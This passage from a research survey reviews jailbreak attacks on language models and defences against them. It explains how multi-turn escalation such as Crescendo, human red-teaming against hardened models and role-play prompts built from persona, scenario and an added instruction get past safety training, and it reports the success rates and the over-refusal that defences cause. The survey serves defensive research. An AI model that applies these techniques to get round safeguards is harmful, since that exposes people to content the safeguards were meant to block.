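The most likely explanation is recency. When the refusal comes at the start, dozens of more recent examples show compliance. Early text can also lose influence as a conversation grows. A refusal placed after the request is the last thing the model reads before it replies. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the refusal acts as a small fine-tuning step that undoes the effect of the harmful examples.

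The paper describes the refusal as shifting the model's activations at the harmful request back towards the region where the model refuses, which can't be right as written. Models like Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so text after the request can't change the activations at the request itself. It can only affect what the model computes later, including the start of the reply. The paper plots how harmful examples move the activations, but has no matching plot with SafeEnd switched on.

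The position test also changes two things at once, because the end of the prompt is both the most recent position and the only one after the request. A refusal there might work because it is recent, or because any extra text after the request disrupts the attack. Testing a refusal after the harmful examples but just before the request would help separate these explanations, but the test didn't include that case. The original in-context defence paper suggested something close to it. This placement would be hard to use in practice, because an attacker can put the examples and the request in one message, and the developer would have to find where the request begins.

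Defensive text at the start of the prompt sometimes works too. In the tests of Safety Context Retrieval, everything the developer added came before the user's message. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of an attack with 50 harmful examples fell from 34.5% to 14.5% with fixed refusals, and to 0.5% with retrieved refusals and the instruction. On the same model, SafeEnd found that ten refusals reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking only from 63.5% to 55.0%. Both studies took these requests from HarmBench, but they used different judges and harmful examples, and either may have set up the other's method badly. Anthropic's earlier result is closer to SafeEnd's, since refusals at the start barely helped, though warnings on both sides of the text worked well. A developer can still reasonably conclude that a short reminder works better at the end.

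### How far to trust SafeEnd's results

SafeEnd's figures are so good that they need a closer look. The attack success rate is exactly 0.0% for all 16 combinations of model, multi-turn attack and request set, including one where every attack on GPT-4o succeeded without the defence. Many-shot success rates are always between 3.5% and 4.9% with SafeEnd, although they range from 10% to 96% without it. A judge that wrongly flags about 4% of safe replies could explain this narrow range, but the multi-turn attacks should then show a similar rate instead of 0.0%.

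The most serious gap is that no attacker adapted to the defence. The example is fixed, short and printed in the paper, so anyone attacking SafeEnd would know what text follows their message. They could write the message with that text in mind, or let an automated search do it. Chen and colleagues leave more adaptive attackers to future work. The multi-turn attacks normally adjust to the model's replies, but Chen and colleagues don't explain whether the attacker held new conversations with the defended model or whether they replayed old ones with the refusal added. In a replay, the attacker's later messages would respond to replies the defended model never gave, so the test would be static.

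An adaptive attacker would probably do better. Two refusal examples seemed to protect Vicuna almost perfectly until the researchers let the attack's search take them into account. In Deep and colleagues' test, repeating the rules after the user's text held up for hundreds of rounds before a severe leak. Neither result shows that SafeEnd would fail, but both defences, like SafeEnd, relied on fixed text around the user's message.

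The main table also relies on one judge, Llama Guard 3. The original Llama Guard missed most of the harmful replies in Chao and colleagues' comparison, although the second version did much better. Chen and colleagues mention the risk of misjudged replies and recommend more human checks. That risk matters here because SafeEnd puts a refusal right before the reply, so the model may open with an apology and then help anyway. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would count such a reply as safe.

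It is also unclear here how many harmful examples the attacks used. The main table gives Qwen's undefended many-shot rate as 39.5% with 32 examples, but another passage gives 22.0% at that length. The table may instead list the worst rate at any length. SafeEnd's figures support this, since the paper also gives its rates of 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen as upper limits across all lengths from 32 to 256 examples. If so, the comparison is fair and only the label is wrong. But if the undefended rates come from long attacks and the defended rates from short ones, the table exaggerates the improvement.

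To keep their data consistent, the researchers began every harmful question in the attack with the same three words. SafeEnd's example begins with those words too, so the refusal may look like the next item in the attacker's list, which would help it break the pattern. Real attackers have no reason to phrase their questions this way, and a test with varied wording would show whether the defence depends on the shared opening.

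### No one has tested a large set of refusals

Published versions of this defence use few examples. The original paper used one or two, Safety Context Retrieval used up to four, SafeEnd used one, and SafeEnd's version of in-context defence used ten. There seem to be no published tests with dozens or hundreds of refusals. The evidence therefore doesn't show that "many-shot" refusal prompting protects a model, although many-shot attacks are well documented.

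The small tests only hint at what more examples would do, and their results are mixed. Adding a second refusal made a clear difference in the original paper, especially on Llama 2. In Safety Context Retrieval, going from two examples to four lowered the average attack success rate only from 18.5% to 16.2%, and on Qwen three examples did worse than two against one of the jailbreaks. In SafeEnd's tests, ten refusals worked only slightly better than one. Anthropic's fine-tuning experiments also suggest that more examples may add little, since examples of good behaviour stopped having any effect once the model had learned that behaviour in training.

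The original theory implies that a developer facing 200 harmful examples needs something like 200 refusals. Nobody has tested this, though an experiment on an open model would be inexpensive. The defensive examples should include helpful answers to harmless requests, because a prompt containing 200 refusals and nothing else may teach the model to refuse harmless requests too. None of the published versions of this defence includes such answers.

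### Over-refusal, delay and token cost

The original paper claims that in-context defence avoids the false alarms that filters raise, but it tested only ordinary tasks. GPT-4's score on MT-Bench rose from 8.89 to 9.24 with two refusal examples in the prompt. Such tasks contain few questions that look harmful, so they are a weak test for over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often in-context defence made models refuse harmless questions. On ordinary questions from real users, outright refusals rose from 1.6% to 4.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.0% to 3.5% on Mistral 7B. On XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking questions, they rose from 6.8% to 11.7% on DeepSeek's model but fell from 8.0% to 6.4% on Qwen2 7B. Partial refusals on Phi-3.5 Mini rose from 8.4% to 22.4%. The increases are moderate compared with those under the strictest defences in the study, but they are harder to justify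 because in-context defence brought almost no benefit on plain harmful questions.

Adding refusal examples to the prompt mostly changed accuracy on normal tasks by no more than three percentage points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on multiple-choice health questions fell from 53% to 36%. Several other defences caused similar or larger drops on the same questions, so the model or the scoring may be partly responsible. It is still worth testing a medical assistant for this drop in accuracy.

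The reported increase in over-refusal with SafeEnd is small. On XSTest, over-refusal rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen, a difference of at most one question in a set of 250. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. The comparison leaves out in-context defence, so it doesn't show which of the two methods refuses more. It is surprising that one refusal could stop nearly all harmful replies while barely affecting responses to borderline questions. If another team confirmed this, it would be as important as the attack results.

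Safety Context Retrieval does not test for over-refusal, though such a test may matter most for this defence. When a user asks a harmless question about a sensitive topic, the search returns the most similar harmful requests in the store. If someone asked how fake charities have misused donations, the model's prompt would include four refusals about charity fraud. The defence barely changed average scores on general knowledge, maths and coding tests, though some individual scores rose and others fell.

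The running costs vary more than the prompts suggest:

| Defence | Added delay | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-context defence, two refusals | About 2% on Vicuna, under 1% on GPT-4 | None |
| In-context defence, ten refusals | About 0.3 seconds on a prompt with 64 harmful examples | None |
| SafeEnd | About 0.05 seconds on the same prompt | None |
| Safety Context Retrieval, four refusals | 66% on a set of exam questions | GPU memory rises from 30 to 60 GB |

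Safety Context Retrieval adds a lot of computation because its search model has seven billion parameters, as many as the models it protects. For a much larger chat model, the same search would add relatively little. The retrieved examples also lengthened generation from 49 to 68 seconds over the whole test.

Token use is a minor drawback of all these methods. At around 30 tokens each, even 200 short refusals would add only about 6,000 tokens to a message. That fits in a modern context window, but the developer pays for the extra tokens on harmless messages too.

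### What an adaptive test would need

A convincing test of SafeEnd would tell the attacker the refusal's wording and position, then allow a search for new inputs against the defended model with the same budget as against the undefended one. Multi-turn attackers would need to hold live conversations, with the refusal added at every turn. People should also try to break the defence by hand, as in Nasr and colleagues' study. For Safety Context Retrieval, the attacker should also know how the search works and be free to write messages that retrieve unhelpful examples.

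Reading every flagged reply by hand would settle whether the remaining 4% is real, and reading a sample of the unflagged replies would show whether the zeros are correct.

The researchers could test why SafeEnd works by replacing the refusal with harmless text of the same length, a plain warning, or a refusal worded unlike the attack. If harmless text works nearly as well, SafeEnd mainly works by interrupting the attacker's pattern, and an attacker who expects the interruption may be able to write a prompt that succeeds despite it. If only a refusal works, the result would better support the idea that one example can restore the model's safety training.

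## Escalation over several turns

Most of the attacks in the last two sections use a single message. In multi-turn escalation, the attacker leads the model to a harmful answer in small steps over a conversation. In the SafeEnd tests, these attacks succeeded far more often than basic many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench requests to an undefended GPT-4o.

### How a conversation gets past a refusal

Suppose a reader wants the bookshop's assistant to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The reader asks how detective novels hide their clues, then which clues in this one are the cleverest. The assistant mentions a pair of muddy boots. When the reader asks why the boots matter, the assistant explains that the gardener left them beside the body, which reveals the murderer even though the reader never asked who it was.

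In symbols, the model's reply at turn *t* is

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where *q_t* is the new message and *H_{t−1}* is the whole conversation before it. Harmful wording in *q_t* is what most safety training teaches a model to react to, and here there isn't any. The harm comes from the combination of *q_t* and *H_{t−1}*. Asking why the boots matter is harmless in most conversations and asks for a spoiler in this one.

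The model also wrote part of *H_{t−1}*. It brought up the boots, so the reader only had to refer back to them, and having helped earlier makes the model less likely to refuse.

The attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. A refusal shows which step was too large, and the attacker can try a smaller one. Many automated attacks can also backtrack to an earlier point in the conversation, so that the model no longer sees its own refusal. This helps because a refusal that stays in the context can make the model more likely to refuse again. Some of the people who attacked hardened models for Li and colleagues in 2024 reported that after one refusal, a model would also refuse harmless questions and was very hard to persuade.

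Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, was the first well-known attack of this kind. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of seemingly harmless questions that refer to the model's earlier answers and gradually steer it towards an answer it would normally refuse to give. The attack needs no access to the model's weights, and a person can do it by hand. Later variants plan the whole conversation in advance, build on small concessions or divide the work among several models.

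### Human attackers against hardened models

The study by Li and colleagues made many researchers doubt single-turn tests. It tested four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content, often turning the reply into gibberish. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to behave safely even while the trainer disturbs its activations. DERTA trains the model to stop and refuse partway through a harmful reply. Cygnet is a commercial system that also uses circuit breakers.

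The researchers hired experienced attackers and gave them 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people worked on each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each, and could send as many messages as they liked. The table gives the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
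| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Cygnet's automated results come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt, so that row is not a fair comparison. The abstract says human attacks had success rates above 70% against defences with single-digit automated rates, but they reached only 51.7% against circuit breakers, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks.

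Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, so none of the defences resisted them for long. The count was strict, because a second person had to confirm each success and GPT-4o then screened the confirmed ones and removed another 6% to 12%.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of using several turns, though, because one column covers human attackers and the others cover automated attacks. The people could send many messages, while every automated attack used one, and the two groups had different limits on effort. About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one turn, but nobody asked the attackers to try with only one. Simply asking for the harmful content was among the tactics that worked against all four defences. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

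The study also reports no result for Llama 3 8B without a defence, so it can't show how much any defence helped against human attackers. One attacker thought the model with latent adversarial training was only slightly harder to break than the ordinary model.

The same study also tested unlearning, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from the model instead of teaching it to refuse. On 43 biosecurity questions, people's success rate at recovering this knowledge was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. They found these questions harder than the HarmBench requests, perhaps because none of the people had technical training in biosecurity.

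These results come from small 2024 models and are now dated, and Li and colleagues tested neither constitutional training nor in-context defence. The main lesson still applies to both: a low success rate for single-message attacks is a poor guide to what a patient person can do over several turns.

### Harmful replies that look harmless inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for the reason inside the model. They first ran an automated form of Crescendo, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks per attempt, against Llama 3 8B and a version hardened by circuit breakers. Across ten harmful goals, the attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original and 54.2% on the hardened version. By comparison, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

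The paper reports 20 attempts per goal, but most of its percentages are not multiples of 5%, so some attempts must be missing from the results. With so few attempts, even the ten-point improvement could be chance. The automated judge's ratings of success sometimes differed from the researchers' own, so for the detailed analysis they carried out five attacks by hand and checked each one.

They then trained probes, in this case small neural networks, to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's activations. They trained the probes on only single-turn examples. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on held-out data.

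Bullwinkel and colleagues kept each harmful final reply fixed and changed only the text before it. They fed the reply back to the model after one, two, three or more of the latest exchanges, and measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probes classed as harmful. The share generally fell as they included more of the conversation, and in most cases the sharpest fall came from adding a single earlier exchange. With the full conversation included, both models represented the reply as closer to harmless text than to harmful text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request, the share rose considerably.

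This suggests that a defence that relies on harmful-looking activations would not be triggered. It also supports mismatched generalisation as an explanation, since what the models had learned about harm from single messages did not carry over to conversations.

The evidence is limited to five conversations, all of them successful attacks on the hardened model. Circuit breakers disrupt replies that the model represents as harmful, so the model is likely to represent any attack that gets past them as harmless. Choosing only successful attacks may therefore have partly guaranteed the result. Running the same test on failed conversations would show whether the probes can predict which attacks will work. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some other difference between the conversations and the single-turn training examples, such as length or tone.

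In another test, the researchers stopped the model's final reply from drawing on its earlier replies. The share of harmful-looking tokens rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. The model's earlier cooperation therefore explains part of the effect in some attacks, while in others the user's messages seem to be enough. Poor coverage in safety training and the influence of earlier helpful replies probably both contribute, to degrees that vary by conversation.

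### Larger tests on newer models

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set of 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long. They fine-tuned language models to write attacks, tried the attacks on a panel of models, and trained the attack-writing models again on the attacks that worked. The table shows the share of conversations that produced a harmful reply on the first try and within ten tries.

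| Model | Llama Guard, one try | GPT-4o mini, one try | Llama Guard, ten tries | GPT-4o mini, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 96.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 88.4% | 93.2% |

The two judges give very different results on DeepSeek's model. In a sample of its replies that people also checked, the GPT judge agreed with them only 13% of the time, and all its errors were harmful replies that it missed. Llama Guard agreed with people 77% of the time but flagged 60% of the replies that they considered safe. On the two commercial models, the judges are closer to each other and to the human labels. A developer comparing open models could reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge they used.

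Song and colleagues also replayed the user messages from the successful human attacks of 2024. One try on GPT-4.1 mini got a harmful reply in 40% of the conversations according to Llama Guard, and 70% according to the GPT judge, even though the attackers had written the messages for other models and couldn't react to its replies.

One experiment in MultiBreak compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful goals. Song and colleagues grouped the goals by the number of turns in each goal's scripted conversation, then used another attack generator to write a single-turn attack for each goal. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn attacks were weakest, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8% (apparently percentage points).

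This comparison favours the conversations, so it does not prove that turns matter. The conversations were chosen because they had already succeeded against other models, while the single-turn prompts came from a different generator and were not selected this way. Picking the five weakest single-turn categories also makes a large gap more likely, because some of those categories will have scored low by chance. A fairer test would put both kinds of attack through the same selection and report the gap for every category.

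In *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), results were less uniform and depended on the attack strategy. Its 4,053 conversations, in English and Chinese, run from three to ten turns and use seven strategies. On four of the stronger models, conversations that drifted gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one were among the least effective. Role-play, reversed questions and arguments built on false premises worked better. With the false-premise arguments, safety scores fluctuated for the first three turns and fell clearly after the fourth.

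The benchmark's unusual set-up limits this conclusion. Each tested model continues a conversation whose earlier replies come from a different model. A model that would have refused at turn two is still given a cooperative turn-two reply at turn three, which makes the test harder for it than a real conversation. But the attacker can't respond to what the tested model writes, which makes the test easier. Gradual drift depends on feedback more than most strategies do, so a fixed script may seriously underestimate how effective it is.

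The success rates are also sensitive to the scoring method. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, scored each turn from 1 to 10, and the lowest score became the score for the conversation. Anything below 7 counted as a successful attack. Nearly all the models have average scores between 6.6 and 8.4, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could move many conversations across that threshold. Using the lowest score also gives longer conversations more chances to fail.

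### Success rates under equal conditions

Papers on multi-turn attacks often give their own method more turns, more restarts or a more lenient judge than the methods they compare it with. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five published methods under common conditions on 159 HarmBench requests. Their generous setting followed each method's original design and allowed up to 50 interactions (one message and its reply) per request. Their strict setting allowed ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each method's own judge with a rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed.

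The table shows the results on GPT-5, the most resistant of the four models in this comparison.

| Method | 50 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, three judges | 10 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
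| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo looks like the weakest method by a wide margin in the first column but ranks second in the last. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-5 barely changed when its budget shrank but fell from 71% to 12% when three judges had to agree, so most of its apparent success depended on a lenient judge. ActorBreaker relied more on its budget. Ranking the threats from the original papers alone would have put them in a mostly wrong order.

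Requiring three judges to agree reduces false alarms, but it also misses more real harm. If each judge caught 90% of harmful replies and their errors were independent, all three would agree on only 73% of them. The figures in the last column may therefore be somewhat low. Chance also affects the scores. On GPT-4o, Crescendo scored five points higher with the small budget than with the large one, even though having fewer tries can't help an attack.

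Zhang, Wei and colleagues then swapped parts between methods to see which ones mattered. The way the attacker writes messages had the largest effect, and success fell substantially when they replaced Crescendo's way with those of the other methods. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message after reading the previous reply, took the top two places on all four models in the strict comparison. The other three methods plan their messages beforehand. The researchers suggest that using the model's replies may explain the advantage of Crescendo and X-Teaming. If so, fixed scripts such as those in MultiBreak and SafeDialBench give a lower bound on what a live attacker could do, as static tests do for single messages.

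### Whether turns matter or only add attempts

A ten-message conversation gives the model ten chances to make a mistake. Multi-turn attacks might therefore succeed mostly because of repeated sampling, which also lets an attacker eventually succeed by resending a plain request.

MT-JailBench gives this view some support. Three of the five methods lost between 12 and 36 percentage points on every model when their budgets shrank. In another experiment, repeating one fixed strategy with random variation in the wording eventually did about as well as creating a new strategy for every run. But the benchmark compares multi-turn methods only with each other, not with an attacker who spends ten messages on ten direct requests.

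Repeated sampling alone could explain Crescendo's 18% success rate against GPT-5 in the strict setting. If a direct request succeeded 2% of the time, ten independent tries would succeed on about 18% of requests. On GPT-4o, Crescendo reached 67.3% with the same budget and judges. To match that, a direct request would have to succeed about 11% of the time, and more than that on average if some requests are harder than others. GPT-4o may not comply with direct requests that often, but someone would have to measure the rate with the same judges to be sure.

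Other researchers have tested whether an attack needs several messages. The 2025 paper *M2S* condensed the human attacks of 2024 into single messages and reported success rates of 71% to 96% on several models, in some cases beating the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to attack another. An attacker limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, close to the 77.4% of an attacker trained separately with up to three turns. The single-message attacker was allowed more text, but its messages ended up similarly short, so it didn't make up for the missing turns with length.

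Bullwinkel and colleagues got a similar result by probing the model's internal representations. They put a whole Crescendo conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The probes gave almost the same readings as for the real conversation, and the attack generally still worked, so the role tags made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion would predict this, because the pasted replies still sound like the model.

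These results don't fully agree with Gibbs and colleagues' finding that the format alone can change the success rate. Safety training may cover one format better than the other, and the less protected format could vary by model.

The evidence best fits the view that these attacks succeed mainly because of the accumulated context, which the attacker uses the turns to build. A finished conversation still works when someone pastes it into one message, but producing that conversation is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their single-message version isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies. *M2S* condensed messages from people who had watched a model respond and adjusted what they wrote. Turns can therefore be very useful to an attacker even if splitting the text into separate messages has little effect on the model.

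Capping the length of conversations is a weak defence, since the same material fits in one long message. Checking each message separately is also weak, because the harm may be visible only when the messages are read together. A defence needs to assess each new request together with everything before it, including the model's own replies.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the attacker the same number of messages in each of four conditions:

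- sending the direct request again and again
- holding live conversations that adapt to the replies
- replaying fixed conversations that worked on another model
- sending those same conversations condensed into single messages

If repeated direct requests worked as well as live conversations, extra attempts would be the main explanation. If live conversations worked better than replayed ones, that would show that feedback helps, and a difference between replayed and condensed conversations would show that the turns themselves matter. The experiment should use every goal in the test set, including goals that no earlier conversation achieved, to avoid the selection problem in MultiBreak.

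### Progress on commercial models

MT-JailBench tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same requests, with the same three judges and the same budget of ten interactions. The most successful method worked on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o and 25.2% of requests to GPT-5 (95% confidence interval about 19% to 32%). OpenAI therefore seems to have made multi-turn attacks much harder.

Succeeding on a quarter of requests is still a lot for an attacker with only ten messages. With up to 50 messages, the best method succeeded on 37.7% of requests under the same three judges, and an attacker who tried all five methods would do at least as well. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these figures indicate progress but don't estimate success rates against current systems.

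Training alone may also not explain the improvement. Zhang, Wei and colleagues note that commercial models may have additional safeguards, such as the safety classifiers OpenAI uses with GPT-5. A lower attack success rate could mean that the model refuses more often or that a filter catches more of its replies. Either helps users of the finished product, but a developer who copies only the training may not get the same protection.

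The basic approach also still works against newer safeguards. Zhang, Wei and colleagues combined parts of two existing methods into an attack that beat both methods on 19 of 21 models, including most of the commercial ones. These tests used one judge, so their absolute success rates are less reliable than those in the strict comparison, but the consistent results suggest that the attack exploits a weakness the models share.

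SecureCAI reports the only multi-turn figures so far for constitutional training, but it doesn't give the number of turns or name the judge. MT-JailBench shows that these two choices alone can change a result on the same model from 71% to 8%, so SecureCAI's improvement should be tested under fixed conditions before anyone relies on it.

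## Role-play

A role-play attack can supply at once the context that multi-turn escalation builds over many messages. It tells the model who it is and what is happening, then makes the request. Suppose a reader asks the bookshop's assistant to play a retired detective who is lecturing on the case in the novel. In the scene, a student asks who did it, and the reader adds that the detective answers every question in full. The request is still explicit. The assistant can stay in character and name the gardener, or refuse and disobey the user's instructions, which makes role-play a clear case of competing objectives.

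### Why a ban would cost too much

Training a model to refuse every request to play a character would stop these attacks, but it would also turn away a novelist who wants dialogue for a villain, or a bank that wants its staff to practise on a pretend fraudster.

Safety training already makes models worse at some role-play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models play characters across the moral range, and found that models portrayed villains less faithfully than good characters and had the most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. A model's general skill at conversation was a poor guide to how well it played villains, so developers need to test villain role-play separately.

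A villain can lie to the hero without giving the reader working instructions for fraud, so a model should be able to stay in a role and still refuse harmful requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model's internal activations are to those of its default assistant character. In one conversation, a user told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker of inside information, and the activations started far from the default. When the researchers capped how far the activations could move, the model still accepted the role but refused the harmful questions or suggested ethical alternatives. This single example shows that a model can do both, but not how often it will.

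### Persona, scenario and added instruction

Most role-play attacks have three parts, though papers often don't distinguish them. The attacker gives the model a persona (such as a retired detective), places the request in a scenario (such as a lecture), and adds an instruction about how to answer (such as answering every question in full).

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured what each part contributes. They wrote four role-play prompts that present the request as part of a professional or historical analysis, and cut each into the three parts. They tested all eight combinations on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, without changing the request or the wording of the parts they kept. Each model replied once to each prompt, with output randomness turned off, and language models judged the replies. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1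 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful help | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instruction | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instruction | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instruction | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
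| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The added instruction increased harmful help the most, by about 30 percentage points on average across the four combinations of the other two parts, compared with 27 for the scenario and 18 for the persona. Removing the persona therefore weakens the attack least, even though role-play attacks are named after it.

Used alone, the three parts raise harmful help by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 points, or about 22 in total, but combining them raises it by 66. A developer who tests personas without scenarios or instructions will find a weak attack and may conclude that the model is safe. Results were similar when Chowdhury and colleagues added a fourth model, Qwen3 14B. Across all four models, adding the instruction to the scenario raised harmful help by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4.

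With all three parts in place, 95.6% of replies were not refusals, but only 80.2% gave harmful help. A judge that only detects refusals would therefore overstate the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points.

The ranking of the parts may not hold for every role-play attack. The added instruction in these prompts covered the task, the rules and the format of the answer, so it may have ranked first partly because it contained so much. All four prompts also have a similar, official tone, and a fairy tale or a romance might work differently. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they have no representative human check of the judges' labels.

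### The models register the harm and still comply

Role-play could work by hiding the harm from the model, or by making the model comply even though it has registered the harm. To find out which, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They averaged the model's activations over many pairs and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If *r* is this difference for plain requests and *δ* is the difference under role-play, then

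ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

measures how much of the original difference survives. A value near 1 means that the model separates harmful from harmless requests about as strongly as before, and a value near 0 means that little of that separation is left. They measured it at the words of the request and again at the tokens that mark the start of the reply, the last thing the model reads before writing.

When role-play overturned a refusal on AdvBench, ρ in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model refused despite the role-play, ρ at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The pattern was the same on HarmBench.

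So the models seem to have represented the harm internally and complied anyway. The information was present at the request but had much less influence when the model began to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues cite similar evidence from earlier work, in which models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning before giving harmful help. The comparison with refused requests is less certain because some prompts left very few refusals to study. One left four on Llama and none on Gemma or Qwen 2.5.

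By contrast, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that harmful replies produced by escalation looked harmless in the model's activations. However, they examined the reply, while Chowdhury and colleagues examined the request, so the two attacks may differ less than the results suggest. Still, a monitor that reads activations might catch more role-play from the request than from the start of the reply. This would need testing, because an average over hundreds of requests can show a clear difference even when individual requests are hard to tell apart.

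Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the activations directly to test whether they affect behaviour. Restoring the missing difference at the start of the reply brought refusals back, on every request in the best settings. This result is optimistic because they derived the correction from the same requests. On a separate set of requests, they shifted the activations towards their average value when the scenario is absent. With only the scenario and instruction in the prompt, this cut harmful help by 54.5 points on Llama and 71.7 on Gemma, but it also raised refusals of the matched harmless requests by 33.5 and 87.4 points. The experiment is good evidence that the activations affect behaviour, but a developer couldn't use this edit as a defence.

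### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken resistance

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for a new task may make it easier to jailbreak, even if the new data is harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training objective affects how much resistance the model loses. They used six objectives to fine-tune five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks. They then tried five jailbreaks, including a short role-play instruction and DAN, a persona that claims to have no restrictions. A fine-tuned model from the StrongREJECT project judged the replies.

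The training objectives gave similar results with little training. With more training on maths problems, DAN succeeded most often against Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), and least often after ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for preferring bad replies. The paper plots the DAN and role-play results as curves and gives no percentages.

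The printed figures average all five attacks on Llama over every amount of training and show a much weaker pattern. For maths, the success rate was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with a method meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. On the other three tasks, the rate was between 10.8% and 12.4% for every method, with margins of error of nearly two points. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning and DPO are consistently more vulnerable, but these averages don't support that. Averaging may hide differences that appear only late in training.

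ORPO was also much less accurate than inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model won't produce it unasked. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Few developers would give up 13.5 points of accuracy to lower the attack success rate by 0.6 points. ORPO and DPO also trained on unsafe replies as examples of what to avoid, so the objective wasn't the only difference between the methods. Developers can reasonably repeat the role-play tests after any fine-tuning, but they have little reason to choose an objective based on this evidence.

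### Training a model to refuse in any character

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, propose that a persona should change how a model talks but not whether it refuses a harmful request. Their method, persona-invariant alignment, trains models for this directly, in repeated rounds. In each round, an automated search evolves personas that make the current model comply, and the model then trains on the attacks that worked.

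The new part of the training is a consistency term. For a harmful request *q* and a persona *p*, it is

D_KL(π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q))

where π(· | *q*) is the model's distribution of replies to the plain request and π(· | *p*, *q*) is the distribution with the persona added. The term is zero when the two match. If we count only refusals and non-refusals, and the model refuses the plain request 98% of the time but only 40% with the persona, the term is 0.81. Raising the second figure to 90% lowers the term to 0.05. Training holds the plain distribution fixed, so the model can't reduce the term by becoming less willing to refuse plain requests.

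The full objective adds DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and supervised fine-tuning on harmless tasks to limit over-refusal. The data consists of 10,000 pairs built from 100 personas, 10,000 ordinary safety pairs and 15,000 harmless examples.

For the main test, the researchers used personas evolved in a different search on another model, Qwen3-Max. The table shows average attack success across seven sets of harmful requests, as judged by a model called WildGuard.

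| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| DPO only | 44.7% | 15.2% |
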